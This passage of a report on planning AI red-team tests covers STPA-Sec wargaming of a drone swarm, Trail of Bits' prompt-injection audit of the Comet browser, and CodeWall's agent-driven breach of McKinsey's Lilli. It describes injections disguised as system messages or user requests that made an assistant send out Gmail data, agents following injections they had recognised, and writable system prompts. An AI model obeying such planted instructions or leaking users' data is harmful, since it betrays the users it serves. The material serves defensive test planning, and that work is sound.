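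Analysts go through the commands one at a time. A controller might give a command when it should not, fail to give it when it should, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Omissions are easy to overlook in AI red teaming, because testers usually try to make a model do something. For example, if an assistant leaves an urgent safety warning out of a summary, the warning reaches no one, even though nothing the assistant did looks like an attack.

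### How the two sides played

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) wanted to know how well defenders could use this method to choose effective protections, and how far attackers could get by using it against them. They started from Sinha and colleagues' complaint that generative-AI red teams concentrate on the model and overlook real-world harm.

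The system in the game was a swarm of drones that watched the perimeter of a military base. A human operator told an AI agent what the swarm should do, the agent sent commands to the drones, and a computer vision model analysed their sensor data. This let one person supervise the whole swarm.

The defenders, called Blue, knew the design. They listed losses and hazards, drew the control diagram, identified unsafe control actions and tried to think of attacks that could cause those actions. They then chose defences, prioritising those that would work against several attacks.

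The attackers, called Red, chose the losses they wanted to cause. They could not see Blue's diagram, so they worked out five responsibilities that any system of this kind would have: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable and on course, and recognising anything worth reporting. Blue's system had all five. Red then looked for attacks that would work however Blue had built the drones, and noted what reconnaissance it would need to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

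Both sides named the same four losses but ranked them differently. Blue put death or injury first, followed by equipment, the mission and sensitive information. Red put sensitive information first, then the mission, death or injury, and equipment. If a company gives its testers only its own ranking, they may spend little time on the loss an attacker most wants to cause.

The hazards also largely matched, since a drone flying too close to the ground is dangerous whatever software it runs. But Blue missed one hazard that Red identified, which was the drone becoming uncontrollable.

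### From a loss to an attack

The most detailed example concerns the swarm's alerts. The loss is a failure to defend the base, the hazard is that the system does not detect hostile activity, and the unsafe control action is that a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present. Red proposed several ways to prevent the alert.

One attack was to disguise intruders as friendly troops, because the system must not raise the alarm for its own side. Blue had machine-readable tags for identifying friendly troops, so the attack failed. Another was to put patches on the intruders, patterned to make the vision model miss them. Blue had considered training the model to resist such patterns and processing the images to weaken them, but the players could not tell whether that would be enough, so they recorded that the attack needed practical red teaming.

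Red also noticed that a drone automatically leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous, so a distraction could draw it away from the real threat. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded. Testing the vision model's accuracy would not have exposed this problem, because the drone would be working as designed.

This sorting helps anyone planning an engagement. The distraction already calls for a design change, and the disguise can wait if the tags are as dependable as Blue assumed. The owner would learn something new from a hands-on test of the patches.

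Red produced 21 potential attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. Most of the attacks that Walsh and colleagues list don't target the AI models. They include jamming radios, draining batteries and overwhelming an operator with alerts.

The successes appear to be judgements made in discussion, since the presentation describes no drone flights. Walsh and colleagues do not report how many people played, how long the game lasted or who decided the outcomes, and their totals do not show whether the attacks Blue missed were the ones that worked. They conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, which is generous given that Blue missed more than half of them. The result is more encouraging for red teams, because Red found relevant attacks without seeing the design. But no other Red team attacked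 the same system without STPA-Sec, so it is unclear how much of Red's success came from the method and how much from the players' skill.

### Who names the losses

The losses an office product could cause are less obvious than those from a failed drone patrol. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) show one way to find them, using a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts and emails the people affected. They list everyone with a stake in the agent, including colleagues who only receive its messages, then write down what each person values and turn each value into a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information, and the colleagues value timely notice, so another is a late update. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses matter enough to address.

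In Doshi and colleagues' example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker involved, reveals the reason for the appointment in its email to colleagues. Banning the agent from sending email would protect the user's privacy but leave colleagues unaware that the meeting had moved. Both failures are on their list of unacceptable losses, so they require the agent to notify every attendee promptly and to leave out private reasons unless the user authorises sharing them.

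For the email assistant, the same exercise might produce a list like this:

| Kind of harm | Possible loss | Who is likely to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The company has to honour a discount the assistant offered by mistake | Finance and sales |
| Confidentiality | A competitor obtains the customer list | The manager responsible for customer data |
| Legal duties | The company breaks a privacy law or a contract | Lawyers and the privacy officer |
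| Safety | A warning about a dangerous product goes unread | Product safety staff |
| Reputation | Customers receive false or insulting messages in the company's name | Communications and customer service |
| Continuity | Staff cannot use their mail for a day | Operations and IT |

A security team could guess most of these but might not know, for example, that one contract carries a heavy penalty for disclosure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a 2026 paper on mapping public-sector algorithms, lists the usual participants in STPA as designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators, who each know different things about the system. But Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, says that teams often fall silent when asked what their system is supposed to do. A team that can't answer that question will also have trouble saying which failures would be unacceptable.

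Someone then has to rank the losses and accept the trade-offs of preventing them. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, took a "goals and losses first" approach to protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. Their design choices included fixed software, no networking and potentially intermittent service. Even if a security engineer recommends intermittent service, an executive has to agree to it.

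A company's list of losses can also leave out those suffered by people outside the company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define losses from the point of view of an AI developer's own stakeholders, such as the loss of intellectual property or of human control over the developer's internal code. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, because a developer's loss can become a larger one for society, but they keep the boundary narrow so that the analysis produces requirements someone can act on. Red-team planners must likewise decide whether to include losses to outsiders, such as the victim in Microsoft's scam test.

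### One analysis for accidents and attacks

Leveson (2020) argues for a single definition that combines safety and security, and for integrated methods of analysis. Walsh and colleagues give a practical reason for this, which is that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one repair may prevent both. For example, if the calendar agent cannot put private details into an email, neither a mistake nor a malicious instruction can make it do so. But an attacker can look for a way round the repair, so adversarial testing is still needed alongside the shared analysis.

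The method also covers paths that look unlikely. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to AI systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. Planners therefore cannot drop the distraction attack just because no intruder has tried it.

All of this depends on an accurate control diagram. Red could infer the drones' five responsibilities because any surveillance drone must perform them. But nobody could infer from an email assistant's purpose that it also has access to the payroll database, and analysts whose diagram omitted that connection would miss every attack that uses it. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The method does make their judgements easier to check.

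The work can also be slow. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The project scored zero on 57 of 70 items from an industry standard, though the standard came out only in March 2025, which partly excuses the engineers. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan. Both helped develop these methods, so they have an interest in an explanation that doesn't fault STPA itself. Even by their account, talented engineers used the method's vocabulary for years without doing most of what it requires. By contrast, they cite a US Air Force team that applied STPA in about one to two weeks before flight-testing an AI-flown aircraft.

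Google's solution is to stop early. Klein's group analysed a planned system for adding road closures to Google Maps after colleagues had approved the design. They found three flaws in the first hour and a half, and a total of seven after about 27 hours of work across five engineers, including the time spent on repairs. By then they had examined roughly a fifth of the control diagram, and Klein says that Google rarely completes an analysis. Seven flaws is a good result for 27 hours, but a team that stops there cannot claim to have covered the unlikely paths.

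Software may reduce the labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model for the tedious listing and leaves the judgement to an engineer. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), people who build products with machine learning still seldom try to anticipate hazards.

STPA-Sec does not estimate how likely each attack is. Klein says that probability is contentious among system safety specialists, partly because an accurate estimate needs a great many samples. The Google Maps engineers rank scenarios by the number of ways each could occur and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing it. Counting the ways could mislead a red team, since an attacker needs only one easy route. To decide which scenarios to test first, planners also need evidence about what real attackers do.

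## The audit of the Comet browser: mapping where data can flow

An STPA-Sec diagram shows who controls what. Trail of Bits, a security company, instead plans tests from a diagram that shows where data can move and which trust boundaries it crosses. Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the firm to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, before its launch.

Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source software beneath Google's Chrome. Its assistant sits in a sidebar, can read the current page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025. Perplexity introduced the browser on 9 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025). That release was limited. Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025)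 dates the broad desktop release to October and the Android version to November. Trail of Bits published its account of the tests, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

### How TRAIL works

Trail of Bits calls its threat-modelling process TRAIL, for Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle. The firm started with Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment, which examines a single component, then extended it to whole systems and added parts of two NIST guides (Trail of Bits, 2025). TRAIL therefore also covers weaknesses that arise between components.

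They start by listing every component in scope. They then draw a trust boundary wherever a security control, such as a password check, guards or should guard a connection between two components. Marking where controls should exist makes missing ones visible on the map. Components that share the same boundaries form a trust zone. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) suggests placing a new component by checking whether someone who broke into another part of the zone would automatically gain access to the new component too.

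The analysts also interview the developers and read their documentation, partly to write down assumptions that nobody has recorded. For each important connection, they ask which threat actors could use it. Trail of Bits calls each pairing of an actor with a connection a "threat actor path". The list of paths helps the analysts notice routes that nobody brought up in conversations with the client. A threat scenario then describes how an adversary might exploit one connection that crosses a boundary.

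A lightweight exercise ends there, with general recommendations. A comprehensive one combines scenarios, investigates them further, and judges how severe each problem is and how hard different attackers would find it to exploit. In a 2022 review of Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a cloud application, analysts found a dashboard with no access controls. Anyone who learned its network address could have used it to study the system before attacking.

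Clients can also use a lightweight threat model to decide which few components to test more closely. For Comet, Trail of Bits adapted the threat-modelling process to machine learning and used the resulting map of data flows to guide its attacks.

### The map of Comet

Trail of Bits divided Comet into two primary trust zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. The user's machine held browser profiles, browsing data and the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. Perplexity's servers held the chats and the agent's sessions. The assistant's tools opened data paths between the two zones.

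The account names three kinds of tool. Each is useful to the user, and each gives an attacker something to work with.

| Tool | What it can bring to the assistant | What it can send out |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a web page | Text that a stranger wrote | A request to an outside server |
| Controlling the browser | The contents of sites where the user is logged in | Whatever the user could send or submit |
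| Searching the browsing history | A private record of the user's activity | Nothing by itself |

The entries in the table follow from a more general map in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), which draws on assessments of several AI browsers. It does not name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The map has four zones: the assistant's chat context, the servers of third parties such as the model's provider, the individual websites the user visits, and the wider internet.

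The firm then sorts dangerous data flows into four classes. Untrusted material can enter the chat context, which is how a prompt injection arrives. Private data from a website can also enter it. Data can leave the context in a request to the outside world. It can also flow back into a website and change something there, for example by logging the user in to an account that the attacker controls.

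The four-zone map is better for planning. Stealing email through a browser means moving data from one website to another, but a map with only the user's machine and Perplexity's servers has no boundary between websites. Trail of Bits called its two Comet zones "primary", so its working map may well have had more. A planner who copied only the two published zones could miss the boundary between websites, which is the most important one.

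Ordinary browsers protect that boundary with the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website's code from reading another website's data. An assistant can get around the rule because it opens each site as the user, with the user's cookies. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven AI browsers and found that their agents varied widely in how they could interact with web content. Comet was one of the seven, according to Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*. Planners therefore need to map data flows separately for each product, even when two browsers look alike.

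### From the map to one impact

The map suggested that an attacker might use the assistant's tools to take private data from sites where the user was logged in, or to act on the user's behalf. Trail of Bits turned data theft into a single test goal, in which the user asks for a summary of a page the attacker controls and the user's Gmail messages end up on the attacker's server.

That theft needs three of the four data flows. The attacker's text has to reach the assistant, the email has to reach it, and the assistant has to send something out. Blocking any one of these flows would stop the theft, much as blocking one step would protect the user of Microsoft's email assistant from a malicious link.

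The attacker in this scenario needs few capabilities. In NIST's terms, they have resource control but no query access, and they don't need the user's password or a way into Perplexity's systems. The user is using the product as intended.

Trail of Bits achieved the goal with four kinds of prompt injection, disguised as instructions for preparing the summary, a security check, a system message, and a user request. The testers built five demonstrations from these and found that many of the techniques worked particularly well in combination. All four relied on the assistant misjudging the authority of text on a web page. An owner who treated them as four separate faults might block each disguise but leave the assistant just as vulnerable to the next one.

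Using one goal throughout made the techniques easier to compare, and anyone at Perplexity could understand why that goal mattered. But readers learn little from the published demonstrations about the other danger on the map, which is that the assistant could take actions the user didn't want. An assistant that refuses to reveal email might still buy something or send a message in the user's name.

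### The recommendations and Perplexity's defences

Trail of Bits has five recommendations for any company that adds AI to a product:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Treat the system's instructions, the user's input and outside content as separate levels of trust.
- Build a library of prompt injections and attack the system with it regularly.
- Give the agent only the permissions its job requires.
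- Validate and monitor what goes into the AI, as with any other untrusted input.

Limiting permissions would do the most to prevent the email theft, since summarising a stranger's web page doesn't require access to Gmail. It is also the hardest advice for a browser company to follow, because the appeal of a general assistant is that it can work across a person's accounts. In its January 2026 article, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, but admits that this would remove much of the convenience.

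The firm's preferred long-term fix is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the sites whose content had entered the chat. If the list was empty, the assistant could contact any site. If it held one site, the assistant could contact only that site, and if it held more than one, the assistant could make no requests. The rule is simple to check, and it would stop an assistant that was summarising an attacker's page from opening Gmail. But it would also remove a lot of functionality, such as comparing prices at two shops and ordering from the cheaper one.

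Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said in the audit account that Trail of Bits had helped "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that the firm's framework now informs Perplexity's continuing tests. Polley also co-wrote the company's research paper on defences, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025. *BrowseSafe* covers one attacker who controls a whole website and another who can only post on a legitimate site, such as a seller writing a product description.

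Their defence builds something like a data-flow map into the running software. Developers flag every tool that might return untrusted content, such as web pages, email, calendar events or uploaded files. They generally don't flag tools that only perform calculations. When a flagged tool returns something, a separate AI model checks the raw text for malicious instructions. If it finds any, the system withholds the text and gives the agent a notice explaining what happened, so the agent can change course and tell the user.

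The detector splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. This is cautious, but it can block harmless pages. If each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless page of ten pieces would have a nearly 10% chance of being blocked.

In the paper's main test, the detector caught 84% of the malicious pages, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It performed well on unfamiliar websites but less well when attackers put their instructions in parts of a page that were not attacked in its training data. In those cases its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. The defence did not cover attacks hidden in images.

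Zhang and colleagues present the detector as one layer among several, which is sensible given those figures. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection usually makes an attack less likely to succeed rather than eliminating that class of attack, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can access email or a bank account.

### Brave's finding after the release

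On 25 July 2025, sixteen days after Perplexity introduced Comet, a researcher at Brave found a related weakness in it. Brave makes a competing browser and was then developing its own agent. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who asks Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which a stranger has hidden instructions in a comment. The assistant revealed enough information for the stranger to take over the user's Perplexity account.

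| | Trail of Bits' audit | Brave's test |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Comet before release | The released browser |
| Attacker | Someone who controls a web page | Someone who can post a comment |
| User's request | A summary of the page | A summary of the page |
| Data taken | Gmail messages | The user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail |
| Where the data went | The attacker's server | A public reply on Reddit |

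Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and made an initial fix. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the fix now worked, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity had still not fully addressed this kind of attack, and updated the article.

Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed and that the company had worked directly with Brave to fix it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both companies could be right if Perplexity had stopped the attack that Brave reported but not closely related ones. Brave has a commercial interest in a rival's faults, but Perplexity did not dispute that the vulnerability had existed.

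In late July, a hidden instruction on a web page could still make Comet misuse the user's Gmail account, despite any repairs Perplexity had made after April. Trail of Bits had demonstrated the same general weakness three months earlier, and its map included the tools involved, so the later attack doesn't show that the firm missed the problem.

There are several possible explanations. Perplexity may have blocked the demonstrated attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, or changed the assistant between April and July. Or the audit may have focused on pages the attacker owned and left out comments on other people's sites. Trail of Bits' public account has no scope list, success rates or record of a retest, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The *BrowseSafe* paper came out four months after Comet's first release, so it cannot show which defences Comet had at launch.

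On this point, Brave's short timeline is more informative than the audit account because it records when someone checked each repair and what they found. A company commissioning an audit could likewise ask the people who found a fault to retest the repair, record the product version and date, and include some attacks that the developers have not seen.

### How often the attack works

A data-flow map can show that a theft is possible but not how often the attack would succeed, and Trail of Bits' demonstrations don't measure that either. In one of them, a trivial, accidental difference in wording decided whether the assistant obeyed the message or recognised it as a fraud. A tester who had tried only the wording that failed would have concluded that the defence worked.

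*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Perplexity and two universities, gives a better idea of the range. It tested seven AI models acting as browser agents in an isolated environment, using prompt injections collected mostly from live websites. Replayed unchanged, the attacks succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker studied each failure and revised the injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%.

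Some of that increase may come from repeated attempts alone. An attack with a 1% chance of success has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. The reason for the increase may not matter much to a browser's owner, because a real attacker can also try again. But anyone comparing two reports needs to know the number of attempts behind each success rate, since "4%" and "95%" could both describe the same agent. A test plan should therefore fix the number of attempts and specify whether the attacker may learn from them.

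The success rate also depends on the goal of the attack. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 41% of tasks that required only a misleading answer, but on 8% of those that required changing something inside an application. The success rate for one impact is a poor guide to another, which is a reason to choose more than one impact when the budget allows.

Chen and colleagues also found that models can recognise an attack and still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when asked about the page separately. A team that tested only detection would have counted those cases as safe. The models were tested in a laboratory set-up, so the figures do not show how often attacks would succeed against Comet with all its defences.

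### Keeping the map accurate

Trail of Bits warns its clients that a threat model records only the risks present at the time of the assessment. It tells them to revise the model whenever they add a component, a trust zone, a kind of user or a connection that crosses a boundary. For each new connection, they should ask whether it breaks an earlier assumption, who could now use it, and what that person would gain. The firm wants someone to answer these questions before a significant change goes into the product.

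This discipline matters more for agents, because a new tool can combine with all the existing ones. Suppose an assistant can read web pages and send requests but has no access to private data. Adding a calendar tool completes the three flows needed for data theft, even if the calendar tool has no flaws and the other tools are unchanged.

Research on Comet since the audit has found several attack routes and targets beyond the published demonstrations. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) describes an attack, found by the security company LayerX, in which a malicious link makes the assistant consult its memory and connected services such as email and calendars. The harm is similar to the one Trail of Bits chose, but the instructions arrive in the link instead of on the page. In March 2026 the security company Zenity reported weaknesses that could expose files on the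 user's computer and a password vault, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026).

In another test, published in June 2026, LayerX got around the safeguards of browsers including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six products tested leaked data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the fault by the end of that month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*).

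The security company SquareX said that anyone who broke into Perplexity's website could reach the devices of all Comet users, which would cross the boundary between the audit's two zones. Perplexity called the report "entirely false" and said that the attack needed a human to carry it out and developer mode to be on, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Both companies have a financial interest in their own account, so a buyer would want an independent reproduction.

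A data-flow map may need correcting even when the product has not changed. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that malicious browser extensions could manipulate the agents in Comet and four other products. Comet had supported Chrome extensions since its launch. A two-zone map would place an extension inside the boundary, with the cookies on the user's machine, even though a stranger may have written it. Reviewing the map only when someone adds a feature would miss this mistake, so reviews also need to check old assumptions.

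Mapping data flows can also reveal harms that involve no outside attacker. A class action in California alleges that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every website a user visits, even if the user has turned off access to their browsing history and never opens the assistant, according to Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026). No court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, the data travels between the same two zones that Trail of Bits drew, and a red team told to look only for theft by outsiders would have had no reason to report it.

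## McKinsey's Lilli chatbot: what public documentation gave an outsider

In February 2026, CodeWall, a London security start-up, pointed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall had no contract with McKinsey, and the agent had no password or inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026, the agent started from a domain name and within two hours could read and change everything in the live database behind Lilli.

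Lilli combines a chatbot with a search of McKinsey's own research. The firm launched it in 2023, and more than 43,000 employees can now use it to plan strategy, analyse data and prepare work for clients. The agent got in through a long-known database weakness. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the attack used $20 of AI processing, which doesn't include the cost of building the agent.

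### What was public

CodeWall writes that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target by itself. In a fuller account, the company's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations that publish disclosure guidelines and meet a few other criteria. So Price decided what sort of target to look for, and the model supplied the name.

Three public items helped the agent. The most useful was the documentation of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses where one program accepts requests from another.

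| Public item | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| McKinsey's disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report security flaws | It put the firm on the list of candidates, and CodeWall later relied on it as permission |
| News of recent updates to Lilli | It drew attention to one particular product, and one that was still changing |
| Documentation of Lilli's interface | It described more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which worked without a login |

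One of the 22 open endpoints had the database weakness. An outsider could learn from the documentation what Lilli could do and how to request it, although the documentation did not cause the weakness. Companies often publish such documentation for outside developers, but Lilli was a tool for McKinsey's own staff.

Other public material could have helped an attacker, though CodeWall does not mention using it. According to D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, McKinsey had advertised that 72% of the firm was active on Lilli. In early 2025, McKinsey's technology chief had told The Stack which suppliers' models powered Lilli's search. From these facts, an attacker could learn how valuable the target is and which outside services it depends on. A planner can use MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues sources of this kind, to look for similar information.

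On 2 March McKinsey closed the open endpoints and blocked public access to the documentation. Closing the endpoints matters more, because an attacker without the documentation could still guess how to reach them if they were open.

### Reconnaissance by AI agents

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes a recent attack that used this kind of guessing. A hostile agent spent two weeks trying to steal credentials for cloud and AI services from Perplexity. It guessed about 28,000 addresses and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It rotated through more than 40 disposable accounts so that no single account showed the full extent of the probing. Perplexity noticed the activity and kept the agent out, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

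Lilli's public documentation probably let CodeWall's agent avoid most of this guesswork and the traffic that might have raised an alarm. The agent in the Perplexity campaign also used public material. It searched code repositories, including their old versions, and unpacked published software packages.

In March, CodeWall repeated its exercise on McKinsey's two main rivals. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes how the agent started with only the name of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and found public documentation for 372 endpoints, a few of them unprotected. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* describes how the agent took 18 minutes to find a working username and password in a file that Bain's website sent to every visitor.

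The agent succeeded against all three companies. CodeWall chose BCG and Bain because they were building products similar to McKinsey's at about the same time, and none of the three posts mentions how many other companies the agent had tried. The posts are good evidence that an agent can do this work, but we can infer little from them about how often it would succeed.

For planners, the main change is that more attackers can now carry out thorough reconnaissance. Reading hundreds of pages of documentation and checking each endpoint once took patience and some skill. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that AI agents did the routine work for a novice who breached 14 companies. A threat model that assumes only hostile states and professional criminals will search this thoroughly is out of date.

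### Stolen messages and altered advice

CodeWall reported two impacts that planners should treat separately. The first was data exposure. CodeWall's agent reached 46.5 million chat messages, stored in plain text, in which consultants discussed client work, finances and mergers. It also reached 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million excerpts from the documents that Lilli searched to answer questions.

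The message count is higher than expected from the public usage figures. At McKinsey's published rate of 500,000 prompts a month, two years of use would produce about 12 million prompts and as many answers. Either usage had grown well beyond that rate or the count includes other kinds of message.

Exposed conversations are a familiar harm. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) discusses the McKinsey case alongside one at Sears Home Services, where a researcher found 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings in databases with no password.

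The second impact is more specific to AI. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says its agent could have rewritten them, though it does not claim to have changed any. An attacker who rewrote them could have biased Lilli's recommendations, removed its refusals, or made it include confidential details in answers that consultants might paste into client documents. The change would have reached every user without a new software release. At 500,000 prompts a month, Lilli would have answered about 17,000 questions a day under the altered instructions.

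| | Exposed messages | Rewritten system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Reading | Writing |
| People harmed | Staff and clients whose business appears in the chats | Anyone who relies on Lilli's advice |
| What investigators look for | Signs that someone read or copied messages | Changes to the prompts, and answers that followed from them |
| What repair involves | Closing the gap and telling those affected | Restoring a trusted prompt and checking earlier advice |

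CodeWall calls prompts "the new Crown Jewel assets", and its critics largely agree. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian recommends keeping a version history of prompts, checking them for unauthorised changes and monitoring them. D'Angelo extends the advice to the rules that determine which documents the assistant retrieves and who may see them, since altering those rules can change an answer just as effectively. Wharton suggests that incident investigators ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether staff need to recheck its output.

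A prompt's value as an asset depends on what an attacker can do with it. At Bain, any logged-in user could read an 18,621-character system prompt that set out the company's report methods and the structure of its database. A competitor might want that information, but reading it would not change the advice anyone received. Planners who list a system prompt as an asset should therefore state whether they are protecting its secrecy, its accuracy or both.

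CodeWall also claims that a rewritten prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some organisations log changes to their databases and keep earlier versions of their settings. With the owner's permission, a red team could test this by making a harmless change to a prompt in a test copy of the system and seeing whether anyone notices.

### What a test of the chat window would have missed

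If McKinsey had hired a red team to attack Lilli through the chat window with an employee's login, the team might have missed all 22 open endpoints. It could have checked whether Lilli revealed confidential research, followed instructions hidden in a document or produced harmful advice. Lilli might have passed every one of these tests, because they examine the model's behaviour and CodeWall's agent did not need to manipulate the model.

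Testers also would not have found the database weakness by typing questions into the chat window, however they worded them. According to CodeWall, Lilli handled the text of users' searches safely, and the flaw was in a part of the request that users don't type.

A tester using the chat might have got Lilli to reveal its system prompt or ignore it for the rest of a conversation. Those would be real findings, but they would not have shown that an outsider could replace the instructions for the whole firm. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, concludes that "the model became the interface to a compromised application".

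Adding an ordinary penetration test to the plan might not have helped. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner had missed it too. Price sells an alternative to those tests, and no public record shows what the tests covered. If Lilli's interface was never in the outside testers' scope, their failure to find the flaw is weak evidence about their methods.

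The security consultancy SRLabs found a similar problem without using an AI agent. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx examined a large, unnamed organisation's publicly accessible assistant. A file that the assistant's web page loaded for every visitor contained the address of the assistant's server. The server was still running in a mode meant for developers, and its error page displayed an administrator's password and the assistant's system prompt.

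That password let the researchers read every conversation, open uploaded files and change the assistant's settings. They also found working login tokens for the organisation's Microsoft identity system. One gave access to a directory of current and former staff, which held millions of accounts. The researchers did not attack the model at any step.

The most serious impact was outside the product. A red team whose scope covered only the assistant would have had to stop before it reached the directory, and the owner might have classed the error page as a minor fault. But a scope with no limit would let testers use real employees' logins to explore the rest of the company's systems. The owner has to decide in advance whether the team may use a password it finds or must stop and report it.

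### What the evidence supports

In a statement of 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm "identified no evidence" that CodeWall or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information.

The two accounts are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kiledjian distinguishes between the data an intruder could have reached, the data it opened and the data it took. CodeWall's large totals describe data that could have been reached. McKinsey's statement is about data that was opened, and covers only client information. It does not mention employees' data or deny that the agent could have changed the prompts.

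CodeWall says its agent saw real employee identifiers and read individuals' search histories, so the agent opened some internal data. But if consultants discussed clients in their chats, an agent that read a large share of the 46.5 million messages would almost certainly have seen client information. The accounts are most consistent if the agent counted most of the messages without reading them. Kiledjian similarly suggests that the totals could be counts of rows in the database rather than of records the agent retrieved.

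CodeWall lists "728,000 files", while the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". CodeWall's post mentions download links as well as names, so CodeWall and McKinsey may still disagree about how close the agent came to the files' contents. File names alone can reveal a client or a planned merger, but exposing the documents themselves would be much more serious.

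Some later accounts dropped these distinctions. Wharton refers to 728,000 confidential files and 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall itself reported 95 "configs", a category that includes model settings as well as prompts.

Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged and fixed it, but notes that CodeWall published no evidence that would let outsiders check its totals. Kiledjian also doubts that the published details support the claim of full access within two hours, since extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow.

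Both companies had commercial reasons to describe the incident as they did. CodeWall, whose founder told the Financial Times that he was its only employee, ended its post with an invitation to prospective customers. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says the hack "doubles as a calling card". In October CodeWall formally launched with $4 million in funding, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the three consulting firms as demonstrations of the product. McKinsey sells advice on AI and had good reason to reassure its clients.

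Bain and BCG also gave milder accounts than CodeWall did. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, Bain disputed CodeWall's description of the scope, and BCG said the flaw affected only an isolated store of anonymised, public data. CodeWall had reported finding BCG employees' names and the pay of BCG's senior partners.

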